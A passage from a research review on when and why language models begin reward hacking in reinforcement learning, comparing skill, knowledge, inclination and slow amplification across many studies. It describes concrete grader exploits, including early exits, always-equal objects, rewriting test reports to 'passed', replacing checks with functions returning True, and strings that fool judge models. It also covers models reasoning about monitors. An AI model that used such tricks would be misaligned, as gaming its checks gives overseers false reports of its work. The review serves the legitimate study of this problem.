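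These models were not learning during the tests, so the results don't show when an exploit would take over in training. Harder tasks also take longer, which gives a model more opportunities to find a loophole. But a lack of skill at the exploit can't explain why the same model uses it on a hard task but not on an easy one.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tasks where a model must infer a general rule from examples. Shortcuts were rare on basic tasks and much more common on harder ones. GPT-5 took relatively few, while the smaller GPT-5-nano relied on them heavily on the harder tasks. The paper suggests that larger models turn to shortcuts mainly when a task exceeds their ability. If so, a more capable model would start to cheat at a higher level of difficulty, and a test with a fixed set of tasks could make it look more honest than it would be on tasks that were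 harder for it.

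## The case that knowledge or inclination is missing, not skill

A policy that could write a working exploit will never use it if it doesn't know that the flaw exists or has no tendency to try. On this view, the success rate is high from the first step, but the attempt rate is close to zero until midway through training. It may rise then because the policy hits on the idea by chance, or because practice on other tasks gives it a habit, such as opening the test files, that leads it to the flaw.

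If models lack the knowledge or inclination to exploit rewards, rather than the skill, then supplying it before training and changing nothing else should make exploits start almost at once. Without it, a policy could go through a whole run without exploiting anything, however well it learned to program. Several teams have supplied it through documents, examples or the prompt.

The view overlaps with slow amplification, because both start with a policy that can exploit the reward but rarely does. But under slow amplification, attempts become common only because earlier attempts earned reward. If the policy was missing an idea or a habit, attempts can become common for another reason, before any of them has earned reward.

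### Documents that describe exploits

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of exploits in advance. According to Golechha and colleagues, who later reproduced the experiment with open models, the Anthropic team continued training a pretrained model on synthetic documents about exploits, in some versions mixed with ordinary pretraining text. After a short warm-up on coding transcripts, they applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. These environments allowed the same three exploits that Golechha and colleagues later used: the early exit, the always-equal object and the file that changes test results to "passed". In another version, the system prompt described the exploits instead.

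The model learned to exploit the environments during reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without the documents or a description in the prompt. Their remark is second-hand and includes no numbers. But each of the three exploits takes only a few lines of code, which a 2025 Claude model could surely write, so a lack of programming skill is an unlikely explanation.

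In the open reproduction, documents alone were enough for both Olmo models but for neither GPT-OSS model, whereas Anthropic's documents had worked on Claude. Both studies were mainly about misbehaviour outside coding, which was much less consistent in the reproduction. Golechha and colleagues tested the models before reinforcement learning began to see what effect the documents had had. Asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on documents mentioned one of the three exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding tasks with no hint in the prompt, they exploited the grader very rarely, and the original models never did. The documents had therefore taught the models about the exploits but made them only slightly more inclined to use them.

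Golechha and colleagues accidentally gave the models trained on documents the prompt that describes the exploits and asks the model not to use them. All four models learned to exploit, including the two GPT-OSS models that had not learned to do so with documents alone. Those two may have needed the exploits described in the prompt, since knowledge that a model can produce when asked about reward hacking may not come up when it is solving a programming problem.

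Besides the documents, these runs needed larger groups of rollouts and a looser limit on how far each update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens. Golechha and colleagues also moved to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, and found that this made exploitation more consistent. The first two changes make it easier to find and amplify a rare behaviour, and the third reduces the reward for honest work. So the documents probably made the exploit happen rarely instead of practically never, and the mechanisms described in the last two sections then made it more frequent.

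Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closer to isolating inclination. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, so that honest solutions had little chance of competing with exploits. The system prompt hinted at the two available exploits, exiting early and special-casing. Before some runs, they first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. Nearly all of those runs were exploiting after 10 to 15 steps, while runs without the documents took longer and some never learned to exploit.

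Jose and Stastny attribute the effect to both the facts in the documents and the documents' positive framing. The framing was probably more important, because the prompt already contained hints about the exploits. But their runs lasted only 24 steps, so a model that never used the exploits might have done so with more training.

Other results suggest that inclination affects when exploitation begins, separately from knowledge. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six variants of the same prompt. All six described the exploits, but they differed in whether they encouraged or discouraged them. The model learned to exploit under all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic with documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack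 without demonstrating it. The model hacked more or less than before, depending on the documents.

### A few examples of cheating

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on answers from a stronger model. If some of those answers cheat, the weaker model may pick up the idea. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how few such examples are enough to cause this.

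The task is an arithmetic game. For example, the model has to combine 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and a second file with the code that checks the answer. It can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or by replacing the check with a function that always returns True.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did so when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the answers they kept, or fewer than 200, were cheats. They then trained eight models from the Llama and Qwen families with GRPO, with and without fine-tuning on these answers first:

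| Preparation | Four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters | Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only Qwen2.5-3B learned to exploit | Only Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit |
| Fine-tuning with 1.2% cheats | None exploited at a sustained high rate, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% | All exploited except Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed near zero |

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, cheating became common within about 100 steps, though more slowly in the Qwen3 models. By the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of their answers.

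A control run with Qwen2.5-7B is more informative than the comparison across models. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The model learned to solve about 78% of the problems honestly, and its rate of cheating stayed near zero. It had almost as many examples to learn from as the model that cheated, but it never discovered that it could replace the check. If skill were what was missing, that much practice should have made the exploit more likely.

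When Qwen2.5-7B cheated after fine-tuning, it nearly always replaced the check, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target. In one answer, Qwen2.5-3B failed to make 57, so it wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175. A model can stumble on changing the target while trying to solve the puzzle, but replacing the check requires the idea of editing the other file. The examples seem to have taught Qwen2.5-7B a particular trick as well as a willingness to cheat, although the two models also differ in size.

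To test whether the smaller models had resisted the exploit because they had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three began exploiting earlier when the share of cheats was higher. Llama 3.2 3B's exploitation rate, which had stayed below 20% before, now reached about 80% at every share. The model could evidently carry out the exploit, so it had earlier lacked a strong enough tendency to cheat, not the skill. But it had also seen far fewer honest solutions than in the first experiment, and may have cheated more partly because it was worse at the game.

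Another weakness of the comparison by size is that the training method also varied. Khalifa and colleagues updated all the parameters of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but trained the larger ones with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. The difference between the columns of the table could therefore come from the training method instead of the size.

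Examples can both reveal a trick and make it more frequent, so the Countdown results alone can't show whether a model lacked the idea or rarely tried it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied exploits that take no real insight. Some judge models accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Any language model can write these, but few would. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched any of 14 such patterns. In three runs of 300 steps each on hard problems, the model never learned to exploit the most easily fooled judge.

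They then added the patterns to the fine-tuning data in varying amounts and trained the model against several judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest product of attempt rate (how often the model wrote it) and success rate (how often the judge accepted it), both measured before training. The pattern with the highest success rate came first in only six runs. Raising the attempt rate was therefore enough to start exploitation, with no change in skill, though a separate test of whether adding more of the patterns made exploitation more likely narrowly missed statistical significance.

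Even so, these runs fit slow amplification at least as well. At its natural rate, the model would have earned only about eight rewards for these patterns in 300 steps, even if the judge had accepted every one. In the runs with added patterns, a pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took over. Without the additions, the model wrote the patterns so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce, so a missing inclination and a very low starting rate are the same thing here.

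### The same ability, different habits

Models with about equal skill can also differ in inclination. EleutherAI first tried to use reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to exploit its flawed graders. Unless the prompt asked for exploits, the models learned to exploit the graders very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's score and a secure grader's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader had missed.

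EleutherAI then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still found about 25%, but Qwen found under 5%. So the two models were about equally able to exploit new graders, but the fine-tuning had made only GPT-OSS inclined to do so unasked. EleutherAI suspects this is also why the Qwen models learned so slowly in reinforcement learning.

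Skill mattered too, since the smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, missed many types of exploit even when asked to look for them. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B also missed about 65% of the new exploits when asked, and a stronger inclination would not have helped with those. Most of the evidence for missing knowledge or inclination comes from exploits that need a few lines of code, where lack of skill was never a likely explanation. Results from EleutherAI's harder graders suggest that missing knowledge or inclination explains less as exploits get more difficult.

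Qwen 3 models don't resist exploits in general, either. In *Steering RL Training*, even the four-billion-parameter version learned to replace run_tests() in every run without being told about this exploit. The model had to learn only one habit there because the same trick worked on every problem. In EleutherAI's environment, it would have had to generalize from one type of exploit to another. GPT-OSS models also aren't consistently more inclined to exploit than other families, since they failed to learn from documents where the Olmo models succeeded. GPT-OSS seems to have picked up the habit from worked examples but not from descriptions.

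The idea that gaming can spread from one task to another predates these experiments. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that were easy to game. The models occasionally went on to edit the code that computed their own reward, which they had not practised. They may have learned from the easier tasks to look for flaws, or they may have learned some of the skills needed to exploit them.

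*Honesty to Subterfuge* tested models that had not trained on such a series, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. They could still game their tasks after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within a single conversation. Their parameters did not change during the conversation, so they must already have had the underlying skills. Reflection gave them the idea of gaming the tasks, although retrying after each failure may also have helped them work out the details.

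*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a more recent experiment in which GPT-4.1 hacked in 28% of cases where doing so would cause significant harm. Fine-tuning it on hacks that caused only minor harm raised the rate to 78%. The model already had at least some of the skill before fine-tuning, so much of the increase probably reflects greater willingness. Like EleutherAI's fine-tuning, the experiment shows that training can spread a habit, but it doesn't show how long reinforcement learning would take to do so.

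### Telling an early checkpoint about the exploit

Researchers can distinguish a missing skill from missing knowledge or inclination by testing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, from before exploitation began. They tell the checkpoint about the flaw and ask it to exploit that flaw. If it succeeds, it had the skill and lacked only knowledge or inclination. If it tries and keeps failing, it probably lacked a skill.

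Suppose a policy starts to exploit its grader at step 150, and a researcher tests the checkpoint from step 50. With the ordinary prompt, none of 1,000 rollouts contains an attempt. When the prompt hints at the exploit and asks for it, 800 of 1,000 do. If 400 of these attempts succeed, the success rate was already 50% at step 50, and the low attempt rate was delaying the exploit. If none succeeds, the success rate on these prompted attempts is very probably below 0.4%, which fits a capability gate. The researcher should then repeat the test at later checkpoints. If there is a gate, the success rate should rise by around step 150.

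Studies need to count attempts as well as successes, because a model that refuses to cheat, ignores the request or solves the problem honestly may still have been able to exploit the grader. Some existing results are hard to interpret for this reason. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 documents describing exploits, including nearly 3,000 about its own graders, and then on ordinary instructions. According to the model card, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), when the prompt described the grader and asked the model to exploit it, the resulting model did so in 2.1% of its answers, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen3-8B. The card doesn't separate failed attempts from answers with no attempt, so the low rates could reflect a lack of either skill or inclination.

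Programming skill doesn't explain the difference between the two models. The version trained on documents solved 7.9% of the problems honestly, about half as many as the original, yet it exploited the grader more than twice as often. It mainly used the same three types of exploit as the original and did not learn the other types that the documents described. A checkpoint can also do badly on the hint test and still succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to amplify the exploit. When many of the training problems allowed those three types, the model was exploiting nearly all of them within tens of steps.

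An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues shows that a model can have the skill to carry out an exploit and still almost never use it. During training, they added a hint to the prompt, a few sentences explaining that the model could replace the check with a function that always returns True. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B did so in nearly 100% of their answers. When they removed the hint after training, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had by then carried out the exploit thousands of times, so a lack of skill can't explain why they rarely cheated without the hint.

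The main complication is that a hint can supply part of the skill it is meant to test. How much it supplies depends on what the prompt contains:

| What the prompt adds | What success would show |
|---|---|
| A request to earn the reward by any means | The policy could find the flaw and exploit it, and lacked only the inclination |
| A statement of what the grader fails to check | The policy could turn knowledge of the flaw into a working exploit |
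| A plan for the exploit, step by step | The policy could write the code |
| The finished code | The policy could copy the code and fit it to the task |

A researcher should therefore start with the request alone and add detail only if the policy fails. The detail that first lets it succeed shows roughly what it was missing. Golechha and colleagues also varied the detail, but during training rather than at a single checkpoint. They gave Olmo 32B subtle hints, detailed descriptions in English or the code itself, and the detailed descriptions led to exploitation most consistently. If the model had been unable to write the code, the prompt containing the code should have worked best.

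How much a hint reveals matters less if every checkpoint gets the same hint. If the success rate with that hint rises from 1% at step 0 to 60% at step 100, the policy has become better at whatever the hint leaves out. If the rate is 60% at both steps, practice on the task hasn't improved that part. The test still can't measure whether the policy could work out what the hint reveals. In EleutherAI's list-sorting example, a hint that the submission and the grader share the list leaves almost nothing to work out, so an early checkpoint could pass the test without being able to find the flaw unaided.

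## Whether understanding of the grader comes before exploitation

Beigi and colleagues measured what a policy understood about its grader throughout a training run, whereas testing a checkpoint with a hint shows what the policy can do once someone has pointed out the flaw. Their paper is the most direct evidence that abilities can develop before exploits.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a programming model from Alibaba, on competition problems from CodeContests. The grader ran an incomplete set of tests and could be exploited in the same three ways as in Golechha and colleagues' experiments: the early exit, the always-equal object and the altered test report. True reward rose to 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12 as exploits came to dominate. The share of rollouts containing hacks levelled off near 65%.

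### Three abilities

Beigi and colleagues tracked whether the policy could judge if a solution was correct, predict whether the grader would accept it, and identify exploitable differences between correctness and acceptance. They expected these abilities to appear in that order, because a policy can hardly identify such differences without some idea of both.

They measured each ability in three ways: scoring the policy's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer), showing the policy the same problems and finished solutions at every checkpoint, and asking it about each ability directly. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as showing the ability.

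The third measure used activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each ability, Beigi and colleagues found a direction in the activations at step 200 that separated high-scoring examples from low-scoring ones, then measured earlier checkpoints along the same direction. The directions ranked a high-scoring example above a low-scoring one 85% to 90% of the time, and 81% to 86% of the time for types of exploit not used to find the directions.

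| Question put to the policy | Step when direct answers passed the 25% threshold | Step when activations showed the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Does this solution solve the task? | 27 | 22 |
| Would a limited grader accept it? | 47 | 43 |
| Is there a concrete way it could pass while failing the task? | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking began near step 164, about 60 steps after the last of these abilities crossed its threshold. Each ability was detectable in the activations slightly before it appeared in the direct answers. But the activation directions came from the direct-answer scores, so they aren't independent evidence of what those scores mean.

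### First use and widespread use

Exploits became widespread at step 164, but an exploit can first earn reward in a rollout long before it becomes widespread. In an example from the paper, the policy was already returning an object that compares equal to anything at step 40, but its reasoning treated the program as a correct solution. Later in training it was unsure, and eventually it wrote that the output failed the task but the grader would accept it.

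The same change appeared across a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, the policy's reasoning treated 82% of them as correct solutions and described 11% as wrong. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%.

The policy therefore used at least one exploit before the second and third abilities had crossed their thresholds, because an always-equal object passes the comparison whatever the policy has learned about it. The early exploits in EleutherAI's work also looked accidental, and Wu and Tang's models rewrote tests before they found a rewrite that reliably passed. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a similar pattern in a task where models graded their own answers and were rarely audited. The models happened to mark a wrong answer as right, earned a reward, and then did so routinely.

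Exploits may even have been fairly frequent by the time the policy could explain them. The hack rate rose from 25% at step 164 to about 40% at step 180, so the odds of a hack doubled in 16 steps. If the odds had always grown at that pace, the rate would have been about 2% at step 103. This extrapolation is crude, and faster growth before onset would imply a lower rate. At 2%, though, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain about five successful hacks, and the policy could have learned to recognise the flaw partly from being rewarded for exploiting it. If rollouts that reason about the grader exploit it more reliably, GRPO reinforces that reasoning along with the code.

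Understanding could still explain why exploits spread. A policy that knows why an always-equal object passes can use it on every problem, whereas one that mistakes the object for a solution will return it only when its reasoning happens to lead there. Understanding would then raise the attempt rate, since the success rate for this exploit was already high. That fits the missing-knowledge view better than a capability gate. Beigi and colleagues report only successful hacks, so we can't tell from their hack rate which of the two rates changed.

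### What the scores measure

The judge models' instructions are to score the first ability, judging correctness, by whether the policy gave a clear, specific assessment of the solution, without using test results. A detailed but wrong argument that a hack is correct could therefore earn full marks. This may be why the policy crossed the threshold for this ability at step 27 but still mistook most of the hacks in the fixed set for real solutions at step 40. The score for predicting the grader's verdict has a similar weakness, because it rewards detailed predictions whether or not they are right.

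For the third ability, the policy has to name a specific mechanism, so a vague or mistaken answer is less likely to score well. But the question includes a finished solution and mentions that a limited grader might accept it. Recognising an exploit in someone else's code is much easier than thinking of one while working on a problem. The scores therefore show when the policy could explain an exploit, but it may have become able to write one earlier or later.

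The policy may have had some of this knowledge before training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B multiple-choice questions about the same three exploits. Before any reinforcement learning, the model identified them as reward hacks. The questions described each exploit and offered only two answers, so they were far easier than an open question. Even so, part of the rise during Beigi and colleagues' run may have come from the policy becoming more likely to bring up what it already knew.

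Beigi and colleagues compared the judges' labels with those of human annotators, who agreed with the judges on 92% of 600 examples. The judges could still be biased. If they mark 25% of answers as showing an ability and 8% of their labels are wrong, all in the same direction, the real share could be as low as 17% or as high as 33%. Hu and colleagues found a bias in a related task, where three judge models labelled the reasoning behind 30% to 35% of hacks as deceptive. A human applied that label to only 24% of a sample of the same hacks, despite agreeing with the judges on 87% to 93% of individual labels. A bias like this could change the step at which an ability crosses its threshold. It could more easily reverse the order of the first two abilities, which are only 20 steps apart, than close the 61-step gap before sustained hacking.

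The order also depends on comparing two different kinds of threshold. An ability counts as present when the policy shows it in a quarter of its answers to a question about it, while hacking must appear unprompted in a quarter of rollouts. People and models can usually explain something on request before they do it habitually, so this comparison favours finding the ability first. With an onset threshold of 2% instead of 25%, the extrapolation above would put hacking at about the same step as the third ability.

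Asking the policy directly at least avoids relying on its chain of thought, where about a third of the exploit mechanisms it could identify when asked never appeared. Written reasoning may also miss changes in reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), visible signs of reward-seeking stayed roughly flat across checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, while a method that ignores the models' stated reasoning found an increase.

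### Forecasting the hack rate

The strongest argument that the scores measure something relevant is that they help predict later hacking. Beigi and colleagues combined them into one understanding score, the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the policy's direct answers showed all three abilities. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the score was about 0.15, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and about 20 steps away at 0.55.

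A score that merely tracked the current level of hacking would be of little use. They therefore grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by both measures and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low understanding score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Checkpoints that hack in 4% and 0.04% of rollouts both fall in the lowest group, but under slow amplification the first is much closer to onset. The understanding score may partly reflect how close a checkpoint's hacking rate is to the top of that group.

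Slow amplification does less well at explaining the bottom-left cell. These checkpoints were already hacking in 15% to 30% of rollouts, yet 20 steps later the rate was only 25%, lower than for checkpoints that had started under 5% with a high score. If each successful exploit only made the next one more likely, the group with more exploits should have stayed ahead. Something correlated with the score seems to affect how fast exploits spread. It could be understanding itself or the kind of exploit, since accidental hacks tied to particular problems would go with a low score and would not spread to other problems.

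The 200 checkpoints aren't 200 independent tests either. With onset near step 164, many of them presumably come from the same few runs.

The score also tracked misbehaviour outside coding. Across checkpoints, it explained 77% of the variation in the policy's rate of misaligned answers to general questions, and it rose about 45 steps before that rate did. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and they put more weight on the score rising first.

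### Changing the grader partway through

Near step 180, when the policy was hacking in about 40% of rollouts, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward. They didn't tell the copies about the changes.

Three copies of the policy were each trained against a grader with two of its weaknesses fixed and the third left open. Sixty steps later, each copy was using the remaining exploit in 49% to 61% of rollouts. Each copy became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more. This is a second case of explanation preceding use, but the copies started from a policy that already hacked often and had probably used all three exploits.

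Beigi and colleagues trained another copy on the true reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while its understanding score stayed close to 0.73. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed grader, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

By the end of the honest phase, the policy's share of sound solutions had recovered to about 49%, matching its highest true reward in the original run. If competition from honest work had been the main thing holding exploits back before step 164, it should have held them back again. But they returned quickly, so falling returns to honest work can't explain most of the original delay.

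The quick return is consistent with the policy having kept its understanding, but also with slow amplification. Hacks still made up 3% of rollouts when the flawed grader came back, so training could reinforce them from the first step, whereas the original run may have started with almost none. A fairer comparison would count steps from the point where each run reached 3%. If the hack rate took 60 steps to climb from 3% to 25% the first time and 22 the second, the retained understanding would be a good candidate for the difference. If it took about 22 steps both times, the higher starting rate would be enough to explain the faster return.

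Two further copies served as controls. In the copy trained with all three weaknesses fixed, the understanding score stayed at 0.73. In the copy trained with a random reward, it fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, roughly the level of an honestly trained policy. Beigi and colleagues conclude that any consistent reward preserves the ability and that a meaningless one lets it fade. But a random reward could also erode other abilities, including giving coherent answers about code. Because every copy began with a high score, the comparison only shows what maintains understanding, not what produces it.

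### Removing the directions from the network

Testing whether exploitation depends on understanding the grader, rather than merely following it, requires an intervention. When Beigi and colleagues removed the three directions from the policy's activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, directions fitted to shuffled labels, or a direction associated with successful coding had less effect. Removing the three directions lowered the policy's accuracy on coding problems with no grader only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding direction lowered it to 44%. Adding the three directions increased hacking.

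This partly answers the doubts about the judge models. If their scores had been noise, removing the directions built from them should have had no more effect than removing the ones built from shuffled labels. But the removal also reduced honest solutions narrowly fitted to the grader's tests, and ordinary failures became more common. The directions may therefore represent a general attention to what the tests check. Beigi and colleagues claim only that the abilities are causally involved in behaviour that depends on the grader.

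Many hacks may also have remained. If the policy was hacking at its maximum rate of 65%, a drop of 26 points would leave the rate at 39%. Either the remaining hacks didn't need the abilities or the network stored some of the same information elsewhere, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

Intervening on something other than a model's understanding of its grader can also change how often it hacks. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies an internal state that corresponds to a task going badly, using no examples of hacking, and argues from steering experiments that this state drives reward hacking. If a model hacks more when it represents the task as failing, a change in the hack rate after an intervention doesn't by itself show that the model needed to understand its grader.

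The removal experiment provides the weakest evidence about timing, because it tests a policy that has already learned to hack. To test whether understanding is needed for exploitation to begin, a researcher could suppress the directions from the first step of training onward. If exploits still appeared around step 40 but never spread, understanding would be necessary for widespread use but not for first use. If they spread at the usual time, it would be necessary for neither. Training might develop the same ability along other directions, so the researcher would also have to keep asking the direct questions.

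### When understanding and exploitation come apart

Beigi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. In Qwen2.5 models, understanding and hacking rose together with size:

| Parameters | Understanding score after training | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

The paper describes this as a threshold, although results from three model sizes can't show whether the change is sudden or gradual. The smallest model also hacked in 8% of rollouts, although it showed almost no measured understanding of the grader.

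Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 ended up with similar scores and hack rates. Instruction-tuned versions scored higher than untuned ones in all three families. The tuned Llama 3 had the highest score of any model tested, at 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of rollouts, less often than the other tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training reduced its hacking. Understanding the grader well evidently doesn't determine how often a policy will exploit it.

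*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post for OpenAI by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examined a larger training run: part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how its environment might reward, grade or monitor it, and it began to search for graders it assumed existed. Over the same period, successful reward hacking remained very low across the training environments. The environments may have had few flaws to exploit, and the model's ideas about its graders were sometimes wrong, so accurate understanding of a weak grader may still lead to hacking. But a monitor that counted such reasoning as an early sign of exploitation would have raised many false alarms in this run.

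In a more closely matched case, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on hard CodeContests problems, with the same three exploits available. After 500 steps, a copy that had seen no documents about the exploits rarely passed even the flawed grader. No other model picked up a hack from seeing its passing programs as examples, but programs from a copy trained on such documents led Claude Opus 4.7 to hack in up to 85% of its submissions. The copy without documents had probably not learned to exploit the grader, though a smaller model in the same family could already recognise all three exploits when asked. It is unclear why the same 14B model was exploiting its grader by step 40 in the work of Beigi and colleagues, but differences in the prompts or the difficulty of the problems could be responsible.

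A policy can also adopt some exploits without understanding the grader. When Lyu and colleagues trained a model against judges that accept strings such as a lone "{", the product of a string's attempt rate and success rate predicted both which string would take over first and when onset would occur. Doubling the product roughly halved the time to onset. Before ten further runs, they recorded a predicted window for the onset. The predicted string took over first in nine of those runs, each time within the window. These predictions used no measure of what the policy knew about the judge.

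However, those strings became established only after fine-tuning had taught the policy to write them. A policy that worked out what its judge overlooked might have started writing them without fine-tuning. Understanding would then matter most for exploits that a policy almost never produces by accident, which probably include the more complicated ones on EleutherAI's list. An always-equal object is a poor test of this, because Beigi and colleagues' policy produced one while apparently trying to solve the problem.

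## Whether skill or step count predicts onset better

Beigi and colleagues could forecast the hack rate from a policy's understanding of its grader, but their forecasts are based on a few runs of one set-up. Skill and step count also rise together within a run. Suppose a skill score climbs by 0.004 per step and hacking starts at step 150, when the score is 0.60. "Hacking starts at step 150" and "hacking starts at a score of 0.60" fit that run equally well, as they do every repeat in which the score climbs at the same pace.

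To compare the two predictors, a researcher needs runs that reach the same skill at different steps. There are several ways to get them, but each one changes something else too:

| Difference between runs | What else it changes |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | How fast training amplifies any behaviour, including the exploit |
| Rollouts per task | How soon a rare exploit turns up |
| Order of tasks | How often honest work earns reward at each stage |
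| Starting skill | Possibly how often the policy tries the exploit, and how often it can do without it |

Halving the learning rate should roughly double the number of steps needed both to learn a skill and to amplify a rare exploit. If onset then moved from step 100 to step 200, that would rule out onset at a fixed step count but wouldn't favour skill learning over slow amplification as the explanation.

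### One starting policy, many onsets

Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, puzzle order, number of rollouts and model size, and they call each combination a recipe. Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The run_tests() loophole was open in 305 runs, and the hard-coding loophole in the other 20.

The same starting policy reached onset at very different steps under different recipes. Onset could come earlier with more rollouts per puzzle or with easier puzzles first. It also varied a lot between runs of the same recipe. For eight recipes, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs at random into two sets of five, and the median onsets of the two sets differed by 24% on average. The step at which onset occurs under one recipe is therefore a poor predictor for other recipes, and a single run is not enough to predict onset in repeats of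 the same recipe.

Changing only the order of the puzzles delayed hacking considerably. Deng and colleagues designed orders that they hoped would delay it, used a simulator to pick the four most promising, and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orders: random, easy puzzles first, puzzles most prone to hacking first, and puzzles most prone to hacking last. But the rate of correct, honest solutions before onset was only 4.7% higher in relative terms.

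The step count at onset nearly doubled while honest accuracy hardly differed. This may not mean that skill predicts onset better, because honest accuracy would show the same pattern if it had levelled off long before hacking began. This exploit also doesn't need the skill that honest accuracy measures, since an empty test function works even for a policy that can't solve anything.

A higher hacking rate before training didn't guarantee an earlier onset either. Common words generally took over sooner than rare ones in Prime Intellect's experiment, but that experiment kept the model and training settings the same. A starting rate can also combine behaviours that are much more likely to spread during training with others that are not. In the hard-coding puzzles, many of the programs that passed only the visible examples were simply wrong solutions. Explicit hard-coding was much rarer at first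 but eventually dominated. One hard-coded program returned the right answers for the three grid sizes in the examples and zero for every other size.

### A forecast with no score for exploit skill

The simulator, SimHack, reduces a training run to three probabilities per puzzle: that the next rollout will be correct, that it will hack, or that it will do neither. The starting values come from rollouts of the untrained policy. Each simulated step then works as follows:

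1. The simulator takes the puzzles that the recipe would use at that step and draws outcomes for them at random from the current probabilities.
2. It weights each outcome by an advantage like GRPO's.
3. It shifts the odds of a correct solution and of a hack on every puzzle, including puzzles that it didn't draw.

Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the shift is

new offset = old offset + learning rate × (A × old offset + b),

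where the offset is how far training has moved the log-odds of an outcome from their starting value. A strengthens or weakens the change so far, and b adds a push from the outcomes just drawn. Both depend on fitted values for how strongly an outcome on one puzzle affects the others.

Deng and colleagues fitted these values on ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, 100 times each, using no training data from those recipes. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean all eight recipes were in the right order.

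As a benchmark, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, which gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. This comparison favors the simulator because the five predicting runs add their own sampling noise to the noise in the runs they predict. A perfect forecast of the typical onset would therefore beat this benchmark.

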